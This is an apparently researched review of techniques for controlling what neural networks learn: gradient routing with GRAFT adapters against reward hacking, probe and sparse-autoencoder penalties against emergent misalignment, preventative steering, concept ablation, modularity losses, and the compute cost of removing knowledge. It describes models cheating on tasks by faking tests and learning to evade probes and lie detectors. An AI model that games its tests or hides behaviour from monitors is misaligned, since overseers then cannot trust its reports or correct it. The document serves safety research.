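Deleting the forget adapter cannot explain the whole effect. It left the frozen original model, which cheated on 30% of tasks, and the retain adapter, so the retain adapter must itself have reduced cheating. It may have learned to counteract the forget adapter while training on honest solutions, but the researchers did not test this. They also acknowledge that a model that won't cheat when told to is failing to follow instructions, which may be undesirable.

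The results are much less impressive without the prompt, because nearly every method then cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. That includes GRAFT with routing switched off, which also solved more tasks honestly than the full method. The researchers trained only one model for each method, and they chose at random which hacks to label, whereas a real monitor would tend to miss particular kinds of hack.

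Another baseline, the inoculation adapter, is similar to GRAFT. Developers first train it only on labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour. They then freeze it, train the wanted behaviour alongside it, and remove it. *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that this suppresses unwanted traits more strongly than a prompt does, but that the basic version preserves wanted traits less well than some other methods. GRAFT, which trains both adapters at once, did better in the Qwen3-32B experiment.

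### Why undetected hacks stay away

Undetected hacks still earn their full reward under GRAFT, and they still update the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the retain adapter might nevertheless learn little from them:

1. **Less exploration.** A model that already earns the full reward from a detected hack has little to gain from trying another.
2. **Inoculation.** If the forget adapter already makes an undetected hack likely, training has less left to change.
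3. **Absorption.** Features already in the forget adapter may take up much of the update.

Reduced exploration explains the Countdown result. The model learned to fake the test, and the undetected hacks never became common. This didn't require the hacks to share any features, but the model had to find a detected hack that earned as much reward as the others. The experiment therefore shows that GRAFT can avoid pushing a model toward undetected hacks, but not that deleting an adapter can remove one the model has already learned.

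In some of the toy environments, the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training, so inoculation or absorption must have played a part. Both require the detected and undetected hacks to have something in common, which is plausible for "actually" and "indeed" but less so for two unrelated ways to cheat. The evidence for absorption is also weak. Exploratory tests with GRAFT did not clearly show the difference between the adapters' updates that Shilov and colleagues had measured in their bilingual model.

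In an appendix, GRAFT's results depended on which hacks the monitor caught. The researchers had tuned the toy environments so that ordinary training would produce a lot of detectable cheating, and they then swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks. In the cities and flattery environments, GRAFT still reduced cheating to about zero, because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks. But in the addition task, the model cheated about 60% of the time.

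GRAFT is therefore a way to avoid rewarding evasion, but it protects against unknown hacks only under favourable conditions. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. All the monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules, so it is unclear how GRAFT would work with a language model as the monitor.

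### Capabilities and dispositions

Deleting a forget adapter is supposed to remove a tendency, whereas deleting a biology module is supposed to remove knowledge. The model may therefore still be able to fake a test after the adapter is deleted. *Gradient Routing* informally distinguishes capabilities, the processing that a behaviour requires (such as finding the shortest path to Ghost), from dispositions, the processing that determines whether the agent takes that path. *Selective modularity* leaves open how to define the two more precisely and whether the distinction helps in designing better methods.

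Cloud and colleagues expect capabilities to be hard to separate during training because they overlap. For example, a security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills. But if the separation succeeds, developers can freeze the remaining representations and train new layers on top of them without restoring the removed capability.

Dispositions should be easier to separate, because an honest and a dishonest module can draw on the same skills. The difficulty is that after deletion, the remaining module has to handle situations that the deleted one used to handle. More training could teach it how, but could also change its disposition, unless the developers use only data with very good labels. This may be why the Diamond expert was willing to walk across Ghost.

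GRAFT's anchor environment addresses this problem by training the retain adapter alone from the start. But developers then need tasks where they are sure the model can't cheat. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks, which people can check more thoroughly.

Some evidence suggests that the forget adapter learned a broader disposition to cheat. After training on Countdown, the researchers gave the model LeetCode problems that it could hack. With both adapters on, it cheated 40% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model. It usually cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its code, which had not been possible in Countdown. After they deleted the forget adapter, it cheated 10% of the time.

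However, the disposition did not carry over to every format. In four of the five other formats tested for the programming problems, the forget adapter barely affected how often the model cheated, and deleting it lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. The adapter had evidently learned some useful skills along with the cheating. A model trained only on the anchor problems did better than GRAFT on both programming benchmarks without cheating more, though one of those benchmarks used the same kind of problem as the anchor.

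The cleaned model is still capable of cheating, because its original weights stay frozen throughout and could already produce every kind of hack in Countdown. Ward and colleagues tested whether a prompt could bring cheating back, but they report no test of further training like the relearning tests for biology. If developers trained the cleaned model further in the same flawed environment by ordinary methods, cheating would still be rewarded, and the model would probably learn it again.

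## Shaping internal representations by other means

Gradient routing controls which parameters each training example can update. Other methods let every example update all the trainable parameters, and instead act on the network's internal activity or the pattern of its connections.

### Penalizing internal activity

A simple probe takes a weighted sum of the activations h at one layer and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Developers with a probe for deception could add its score to the loss:

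$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\sigma(w \cdot h)$$

Here w contains the probe's weights, σ is the function that produces the score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Backpropagation runs through the probe, so each training step pushes the activations toward a lower score. The score can fall because the model has stopped being deceptive, or because it now represents deception in a way the probe doesn't detect.

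Suppose two internal signals, a and b, produce an unwanted behaviour of strength a + b. The training data favour a strength of 1, and the probe reads only a:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b)^2 + \tfrac{9}{2}a^2$$

Both signals start at 0. Training can change *a* quickly, with a learning rate of 0.1, but *b* only slowly, with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Training steps | a (read by the probe) | b | Strength of the behaviour |
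|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

After 100 steps the penalty seems to work, since the behaviour would be at nearly full strength without it. By step 5,000 the behaviour is back, and the probe's reading is lower than before.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, saw something similar in a language model. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. This is a demanding test because the model has to learn to give such advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere.

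They penalized features from a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe's score. To choose the features, they first let a copy of the model become misaligned and looked for features in the 20th of its 32 blocks whose activity had changed. They then checked whether strengthening a feature's effect made the original model misbehave, and whether reversing it made the misaligned copy behave better. Twenty features passed. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss:

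$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\Big]$$

In this formula, z_k is the activity of feature k and z_k^base is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. K⁺ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

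Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time on prompts that were not used to choose the features. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but then 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the blocks after the 20th avoided most of the incoherence and still reduced misalignment to 3%. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six other kinds of bad training data, such as incorrect legal advice. Penalizing random features, or only those that had changed most, helped partly or not at all.

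These results come from one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later blocks, so its return did not depend on changes to those blocks. Replacing the activity at block 20 with the original model's removed the misalignment, so the signal causing it was already present at that block. A new search there found other features that could cause misalignment, and penalizing those as well kept the misalignment rate lower when they repeated the longer training. Most likely, training had built up signals that the penalty did not cover, like b in the example.

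### Losing a property or hiding it

*Steering RL Training* measured the cheating itself and found that the probe penalty stopped it, so the model had not just learned to fool the probe.

The difference may come from how the penalty reaches the network. In reinforcement learning, developers subtract it from the reward, so the model has to produce an answer that fools the probe before training can reinforce that answer. When the penalty is in the loss, the gradient runs through the probe and shows how to change the activations to lower the score. However, the two experiments also differed in the behaviour, the model and the length of training, so they can't show whether this is the reason.

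*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that preference learning, in which models train on comparisons between answers, can either make a model more honest or teach it to evade the lie detector. In one example, the detector's verdict depended heavily on whether an answer was true, and the detector worked fairly well even on answers unlike those it had trained on. But it also relied to some extent on irrelevant patterns, and the researchers could write an answer by hand that exploited them. If a person can write such an answer, a model might learn to do so in training.

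Developers therefore can't judge a penalty by the probe they trained against. They need a test that wasn't used in training, preferably one that measures the behaviour directly. They also need to repeat the test as training continues, because an early test of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model would have missed the misalignment that returned later.

### Supplying an unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, temporarily gives a model the trait that its developers want it not to learn. They start with a persona vector, the difference between the model's average activity on answers that show the trait and its average activity on answers that show the opposite:

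$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{anti-trait}}$$

During fine-tuning, the program adds εv to the activations at one layer, where ε sets the strength. After fine-tuning, the developers stop adding it.

To see how this could work, let h be the model's own activity along the vector, starting at 0, and suppose the training data call for a total of t:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(t - (h + \varepsilon)\big)^2$$

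Training moves h toward t − ε. Suppose t is 1. Without steering, h ends at 1 and the model has learned the trait. With ε = 1, the vector already supplies the full target, so h stays at 0. With ε = 2, the vector exceeds the target, so training pushes h down to −1, and h stays there when the developers remove the vector.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model was fine-tuned on answers written in an "evil" persona, such as advice to gaslight and isolate someone to make them more open to other perspectives. A language model rated the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 new questions for evil, from 0 to 100. The average was 91.7 without steering, 33.3 with ε = 2 and 2.8 with ε = 9. Random vectors of the same length barely helped. Steering also worked on a model that was already evil. After more training on the same data with steering,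 it scored 61 points lower than a model that had the same training without steering.

Grant and colleagues found that adding the vector lowered the loss on evil answers only when the steering was weak, with the lowest loss at ε = 0.75. At ε = 2 the loss was higher than without steering (3.97 against 3.70), yet the protection was much better. This does not fit the common explanation that the vector "explains away" the evil in the data and leaves less for the weights to learn, because the loss should then fall. The results match the example with h, in which the loss before training is lowest at ε = t, and any stronger vector makes training push in the opposite direction. In the real model, the gradient along the persona vector also changed from strengthening the trait to weakening it. After training with steering, the model's own activity along the vector was lower than the original model's.

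Strong steering also blocks learning that the developers want. In another version of the experiment, all the evil answers were in capital letters, a harmless habit. Without steering, 99.4% of the fine-tuned model's output was in capitals. With ε = 2, this fell to 50.8%. The settings that removed nearly all the evil also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

Steering works less well on other traits, as with reward hacking at Countdown. In Grant and colleagues' tests, it reduced the score for hallucination (made-up facts) only from 99.3 to 86.0. It had almost no effect on this trait in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

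Steering can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the trait being steered. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on answers that showed hallucination or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on hallucinated answers, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72.3% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test. The strongest steering reduced this to 4.4%, although the model still scored 77.3% for hallucination.

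Other side effects were unwelcome. When Tang and colleagues steered a 14-billion-parameter model against sycophancy, its compliance rose from 42% to 59% on one safety test, fell slightly on another and did not change on HarmBench. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the changes in compliance. But each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

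### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a direction away instead of adding one. The developers choose a direction in the network's activity that represents an unwanted concept. If v̂ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the program replaces the activations h during fine-tuning with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

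For example, if h is (3, 4) and v̂ is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). Later layers have to fit the training data without the concept. The gradient passes back through the same operation, so it has no component along v̂ either. After fine-tuning, the developers stop removing the component along v̂, hoping that the model has learned a solution that doesn't use the concept.

Removing the concept from the forward pass seems important, because blocking only the gradient has little effect. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient along the evil vector at every layer, without steering, the model still scored 89.6 for evil after one pass through the data, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. The model evidently learned the trait through other directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a small set of persona directions fixed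 before fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations eliminated misalignment, but removing them from the weight gradient did not.

This supports concept ablation only indirectly. A model may behave well while a concept is missing and misbehave once the concept is available again, and the developers would release the model with the concept available.

Choosing the wrong direction could also make misalignment worse. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct that became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Removing a misalignment direction taken from that version reduced its misalignment, but removing one taken from a version fine-tuned on insecure code significantly increased it. The researchers removed these directions after training, so the result may not apply exactly to removing them during fine-tuning, but it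 suggests that a direction found with one dataset may be wrong for another.

### Rewarding modularity without choosing what each module holds

A developer could also encourage a network to divide itself into modules and hope that the modules turn out to be meaningful. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on each side of a layer into k clusters and measured how much of the layer's total squared weight connected neurons in matching clusters:

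$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\;\mathbb{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

W_ij is the weight between neuron i on one side and neuron j on the other. C is 1 when no connection crosses between clusters, and about 1/k when the weights are random. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best two clusters that Golechha and colleagues found had a C of only about 0.6.

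They then trained networks with the clusterability loss, which rewards a high C:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

They arbitrarily assigned neurons to four clusters of equal size. On CIFAR-10, the trained network was more than 95% accurate for every class. To find the circuit for each class, the researchers removed connections that did not affect the result. The circuits in an ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average. The loss directly penalized only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections could not account for the difference, and the rest of the network must have reorganized too.

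The clusters were no more specialized than those in an ordinary network. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary network also specialized in particular classes. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, its clusters did not specialize in any branch of chemistry, with or without the clusterability loss. The clustered model also performed worse.

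The formula for C does not refer to trucks or chemistry, so a network can raise C by separating its connections in any way that keeps the task loss low. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a similar result with a loss that favours a spatial arrangement of neurons. This loss clustered the neurons that jointly produce a prediction, but it did not make individual neurons more specific to one class.

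Groups of neurons may also be the wrong place to look for modularity. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, examined vision models, language models and networks trained on several cognitive tasks. Many had separate sets of directions in their activity for separate functions, but no separate groups of neurons. Each direction could mix many neurons. In the networks for cognitive tasks, disabling one set of directions impaired one task but not another, and disabling a different set did the reverse. A loss that counts connections between neurons would miss this kind of modularity.

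Competition between modules can also encourage specialization. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux, 2026) found that modules specialized under both sparse and dense training, but only the sparsely trained ones worked alone. The densely trained modules depended on one another, so removing one could also damage the others, which matters for access control and deletion.

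### How these methods compare with gradient routing

| Method | What developers supply | Changes the loss | Effect of more training | Works on a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | A probe or harmful features | Yes | Misalignment returned in *BLOCK-EM* | Yes |
| Preventative steering | Examples with and without the trait | No, but it changes the forward pass | Unclear once steering stops | Yes |
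| Concept ablation | A direction for the concept | No, but it changes the forward pass | Unclear once ablation stops | Yes |
| Clusterability loss | Number and size of clusters | Yes | Unclear once the loss stops | Yes, for fine-tuning |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some examples | Not in its basic form | Depends on what was removed | Yes with GRAFT, while SGTM and GRAM train from scratch |

**Labels.** Steering and activation penalties don't require labels for the fine-tuning data, which helps when nobody can tell which examples will teach a trait. But developers must already know which trait to look for. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, for example, had to produce a misaligned model before they could prevent misalignment. Gradient routing requires more labelling but lets developers separate many things at once. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues gave each of up to 20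 topics its own module, and topics whose modules were switched off still scored well below those they kept.

A penalty on activations depends only on the model's internals, but it changes the training objective, so it counts as behavioural supervision and carries the same risk of evasion. Preventative steering doesn't reward a low reading on any detector, but like SGTM, it changes the prediction used to compute the loss.

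Fine-tuning with steering leaves developers no module to delete, and the finished model could still learn the unwanted trait if somebody trained it again on the same data without the steering vector. Gradient routing has resisted further training better when the target is knowledge, since models trained with SGTM were slow to relearn biology, but it has not been shown to have the same advantage for unwanted behaviour.

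**Pretrained models.** A developer who already has a large model and wants to fine-tune it on questionable data can use steering immediately, or add GRAFT's adapters if a monitor can flag some of the bad examples. Removing hazardous knowledge is harder, because pre-training has already spread it through the network. The experiments with steering and activation penalties all concerned traits and behaviour, so they are not evidence that either method could remove such knowledge.

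## What the structure costs, and which capabilities resist separation

Developers who want to delete knowledge cleanly usually have to separate it during pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute. Estimates of the extra compute range from a few per cent of training compute to a factor of five or more. Newer methods add less, but researchers have also measured the overhead in different ways.

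### Measured costs

A common scale makes the figures easier to compare. Suppose a finished model does as well on the material its developers wanted to keep as an ordinary model trained with a fraction r of the same compute. Its alignment tax is then roughly

$$\text{tax} = \frac{1}{r}$$

A model with r = 0.95 has a tax of 1.05, so its developers would need about 5% more compute to make up the difference. A tax of 10 corresponds to r = 0.1.

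| Experiment | Compared with | Result on material to keep | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 masks, children's stories (28M parameters) | Filtered model | Higher loss | Not converted |
| 2024 masks, virology (0.7B) | Same model before deletion | Loss up 1.94, or 0.03 after repair and retraining | Not converted |
| 2024 masks, Wikipedia (254M) | Weakly filtered model | Level reached after 20% of training | About 5 |
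| SGTM, bilingual stories (64M) | Filter that misses 1% | Level reached after 80% of training | About 1.25 |
| SGTM, Wikipedia, general topics (254M) | Ordinary model | 5% or 6% compute penalty | 1.05 or 1.06 |
| SGTM, Wikipedia, related subjects (254M) | Ordinary model | 38% compute penalty | 1.6 |
| GRAM, children's stories (26M) | Ordinary model | Compute ratio of 0.94 | 1.06 |
| GRAM, four dual-use domains (800M) | Ordinary model | Compute ratio of 0.96 | 1.04 |

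*Gradient Routing* (2024) reports raw loss values. After the deletion, the virology model's loss on ordinary web pages rose by only 0.03, or about 1%. This figure compares the routed model before and after the deletion, so it leaves out any increase in loss that routing caused during training.

To estimate SGTM's tax on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve to their losses:

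$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}$$

Here ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute, and α and β are constants fitted separately for biology, related subjects and general topics. As with GRAM's compute ratio, inverting the curve converts a loss into compute. If β were 0.1, for example, a loss 0.5% above the ordinary model's would mean a compute penalty of 5%, and a tenfold compute penalty would mean a loss 26% higher.

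The paper gives the penalty on general topics as 5% in two places and 6% in two others, all for the same comparison, and doesn't explain the difference. Rounding could explain it. If SGTM matched an ordinary model trained with 5.4% less compute, it would need 5.7% more compute to catch up, and these numbers round to 5 and 6. But the appendix uses the word "penalty" for both figures, so a mistake is just as likely.

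The choice of comparison affects the result more than the missing percentage point does. Because the filtered models had trained on extra general text, they did as well on general topics as an ordinary model with 10% or 15% more compute. SGTM's shortfall against the filtered models is about 14% to 17%, which is the relevant figure for a developer choosing between SGTM and filtering.

The taxes of 5 and 1.25 are probably too low, because they come from comparing a finished model with a snapshot of an unfinished one. Shilov and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate during training, which usually brings the loss down near the end. A complete run with 20% of the compute would therefore do better than a long run stopped 20% of the way through. Roland and colleagues also calculate GRAM's compute ratio from the progress of a single run, so the same caution may apply to it.

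GRAM also adds parameters. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the four modules had 49.2 million parameters each and together made the model about a quarter larger. Every module was off for most training batches, so the additions increased memory use more than computation. In the experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues instead made the core narrower to leave room for a module. With all modules off, the GRAM model's MLPs had 1,856 neurons per layer, compared with 2,048 in the ordinary model, which may explain part of the ratio of 0.94.

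The amount of data that developers route seems to matter more than the number of modules. When Roland and colleagues set aside a fixed 20% of the stories and varied the number of topics they covered from 4 to 20, the ratio for general stories stayed at about 0.88, compared with 0.94 when they set aside only four of the 48 topics. The damage in the 2024 story experiment also grew with the amount of data routed. This is encouraging for removing hazardous material, which makes up a tiny share of ordinary training data.

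### The doubt about a tenfold tax

Readers of the forum version of the blog post *Gradient Routing*, published on 6 December 2024, quickly asked about the tax. One pointed out that researchers had tried modular training before and it never caught on, because a single combined model can share its parameters more efficiently. Another later recommended the post as one of the ten best of 2024, but was unsure whether techniques like gradient routing could ever get the tax below tenfold. This reader still thought a lot could be done, for example by combining gradient routing with DEMix.

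GRAM roughly combines DEMix's separate module for each domain with gradient routing. One of the original developers had estimated about a 40% chance that a modest change to the 2024 set-up would make the separation more stable and reduce its drawbacks. SGTM's parameter masks look like such a change.

All the later figures in the table are far below ten, which is strong evidence against the doubt for small models but doesn't settle it for commercial ones. No one has measured SGTM's tax above 254 million parameters or GRAM's above 5 billion, and both sets of figures measure how well the models predict text, not how well they perform tasks. Shilov and colleagues also used a simple transformer, whereas many modern models are mixtures of experts.

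The tax can also be much higher for a company that wants to keep the module. With SGTM's standard settings and the module still in place, the model predicted biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, a tax of nearly seven, so that version would offer medical researchers very little.

Shilov and colleagues got a better result by loosening the separation. They enlarged the module from 64 to 256 neurons per block, let biology articles update the embeddings and the MLP neurons' outgoing weights, and gave more of the general articles a retain label. Before deletion, the compute penalty on biology fell from 85% to 30%, and the model was about as good as an ordinary one on everything else. After deletion, the penalty on biology was 88%, compared with 99% under the standard settings and 95% for the weak filter. The loosened version therefore preserves general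 performance and keeps most of the biology available before deletion, but it removes biology less thoroughly than the weak filter does.

### Costs outside the training run

Filtering and gradient routing both need labels, but gradient routing can need more because SGTM also relies on retain labels. Shilov and colleagues could use Wikipedia's own classifier, but a developer who wants to isolate a specialized kind of weapons research would first have to define that category and build a classifier for it.

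The 2024 method was sensitive to which data its developers routed, where they sent it and how strongly they masked the gradients. They worried that finding good settings might take too much compute for larger models. GRAM has fewer settings to choose, but the best ones may not carry over from one experiment to the next. In the children's stories experiment, the core learned from 30% of the restricted batches, and a random module was switched on for 50% of the general ones. In the larger experiment, the figures were 50% and 20%. The compute ratio includes only the final run. Twenty trial runs, each using 1% of the final run's compute, would together use several times the extra compute measured for GRAM.

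Structuring the network this way complicates the training program, which has to switch parts of the network on and off from batch to batch. Both SGTM and GRAM also use a separate optimizer for each set of parameters. Small implementation details can cause problems, as the batch-splitting fault in GRAM's training program did. In a commercial training run, a similar fault might waste months of work.

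Developers have to choose the modules before pre-training, but they can't test a deletion properly until afterwards. They may then find that a module was too small, or that a subject nobody had listed is dangerous. Repairing this with more routing could be difficult. The original team could not get Expand, Route, Ablate to work as a fine-tuning method for removing knowledge. Data filtering has much the same problem, since the model has to be trained again if the filter missed a dangerous subject. With either approach, developers could fall back on post-hoc unlearning, though further training can usually bring the removed knowledge back.

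### Why five digits are enough for ten

Some capabilities are hard to separate because of what the network has to learn. In the simplest example, the autoencoder trained only on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 could also encode 5 to 9.

A calculator display illustrates why, since it draws every digit with the same seven bars. The digit 0 uses all of them except the middle one, and 4 uses the middle one, so a person who had seen only 0 to 4 would know every bar and could describe a 5 or an 8. Handwriting is less regular, but a 3 and an 8 still share most of their curves.

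To keep the two groups of digits apart, a network would need two sets of seven bars, one for 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9. That doubles the length of the code without improving any of the pictures, so ordinary training doesn't favor it. This is probably why the masks had to be combined with a heavy penalty on large values in the code, which would have raised the loss when both halves responded to the same picture.

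This is entanglement, a dependence between capabilities that makes it hard to learn one without the other. The researchers also saw a milder form of it when they tried to separate the classes in a set of small photographs, where every class depends on the same edge detectors. One of them did not expect larger models or datasets to help, because the goal was so unnatural. They thought routing only a few classes might be easier, but had not tried it.

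### Virology within biology

Virology depends on general biology. To understand how a virus copies itself, a model has to know about cells, genes and proteins, which any biology textbook covers. Cloud and colleagues argue that a model trained without material on biological weapons may therefore still be able to work out much of it from general biology, and that a filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless for biology. They hope that gradient routing can isolate a narrower set of capabilities. But they accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing might make the trade-off less severe.

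Their own virology experiment doesn't test that hope. The 20 words they routed included "DNA", "RNA", "gene", "cell" and "tumor", which are used throughout biology. They measured the damage on educational web pages and on papers from the hazardous collection, but not on harmless biology. The reported losses would look much the same whether the module held only virology or a large part of molecular biology.

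The evidence of lasting removal was also weaker than it first appeared. A reader objected that repeating two virology papers ten times was much weaker training than the repair on ordinary web pages. The researchers then retrained the model on ordinary training data, which includes some text of both kinds. The loss on web pages returned almost to its original level. The loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its original level, compared with 0.18 above it in the first test.

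SGTM's results on Wikipedia are more informative because Shilov and colleagues measured the neighbouring subjects separately. A filter that removed only the articles labelled as biology imposed a compute penalty of 7% on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Any method that removed the same articles would probably do similar damage, because some of their content is useful for medicine. SGTM imposed a penalty of 38% on these subjects, but it also removed more biology than the filter did. The extra damage may come partly from this more complete removal and partly from the method itself, and the experiment can't separate the two.

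### Knowledge of people within ordinary text

Alex Turner gave a harder example in his 2024 talk *Gradient Routing*. Developers might want a model that can help with machine learning research but doesn't think much about how to manipulate them. Yet a model learns about human psychology just by predicting text, because inferring what people want and believe helps it continue a novel, a negotiation or an argument.

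Developers could not collect knowledge about people in one module by labelling a few subjects. If they routed only psychology textbooks to it, the rest of the network would still learn about people from other text. Routing all text that involves people would mean routing most of the training data, and the experiments with children's stories suggest that this would greatly reduce performance. GRAM's module for bygone eras had a milder form of this problem, since the core learned much of the same material from other stories.

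Deletion might not even be desirable. The same knowledge of what people want supports both help and manipulation, so a model without it would be a poor assistant. For such cases, Cloud and colleagues suggest leaving the module in place and monitoring when it becomes strongly active. A developer could then restrict or review the model's work at those moments. This avoids the damage from deletion but still requires a module that corresponds to the capability. It would also raise many false alarms if the module became active whenever the model interpreted a user's request.

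### A poor method or a difficult goal

When a separation fails, developers need to know whether a better method would help. A filtered model offers a rough way to find out, because it shows how much a network suffers simply from lacking the material:

$$L_{\text{routed}} - L_{\text{ordinary}} = (L_{\text{filtered}} - L_{\text{ordinary}}) + (L_{\text{routed}} - L_{\text{filtered}})$$

All the losses here are measured on the material that developers want to keep. The first bracket estimates the increase in loss due to the goal, and the second estimates the increase due to the method. The split is approximate because a filter that misses documents makes the first estimate too low, and because a routed model can learn useful things from restricted text that a filtered model is never trained on.

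The 2024 masks on Wikipedia did far worse than the filter on general topics because the method was poor, not because biology is that hard to separate. SGTM closed almost all of the gap with a module of the same size on the same task.

Computer security is harder to separate. GRAM and LoRA both left the model good at predicting security papers because those papers overlap with general text and code, and a better mask can't fix that. Developers would also have to remove some of the general material, which would make the model worse at programming.

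The digits are an intermediate case. Without the heavy penalty, filtering the training data also failed to produce a specialized code, so the difficulty wasn't specific to gradient routing. With the penalty, routing did split the digits. A network can therefore meet a goal that is unnatural for it, and the practical question is how much developers will sacrifice to achieve that.

### What scale does to the cost

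The tax does not appear to grow with model size. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's shortfall on the material it kept stayed small, while the gap on the removed domains widened. If the tax stayed at 1.04, the structure would add about $40 million to a $1 billion training run, whereas a tenfold tax would add $9 billion.

The widening gap also suggests that entanglement, as measured by the compute ratio, becomes less severe as models grow. Roland and colleagues suspect that larger models gain more from details found only in virology papers. If so, a module can hold those details without taking much from the rest of the network.

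SGTM's falling leakage suggests the same, but leakage is a proportion, and the amount of data grows too. The 64-million-parameter model trained for about eight times as many steps as the 8-million-parameter one, with batches of the same size. If a classifier misses the same share of documents in both cases, leakage must fall more than eightfold for the larger model to absorb less unwanted material in total. At commercial scale, if there were a thousand times as many missed tokens as in the bilingual experiment, leakage would have to fall from about 0.007 to about 0.000007 to keep the total the same. Shilov and colleagues tested four small models, which can't show whether leakage would fall that far.

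Larger GRAM models were also still better than smaller ones at the removed domains. The danger from a model that can help make a weapon depends on what it can do, not on how far it falls behind an ordinary model of its size.

Developers who need to keep a dangerous ability below a fixed level may therefore have to remove more as their models grow, because a larger model can work out more from neighbouring subjects. Removing those subjects as well can greatly weaken the model in them. When the strict filter on Wikipedia did this, the compute penalty on the neighbouring subjects rose from 7% to 67%, while the penalty on biology rose only from 95% to 96%.
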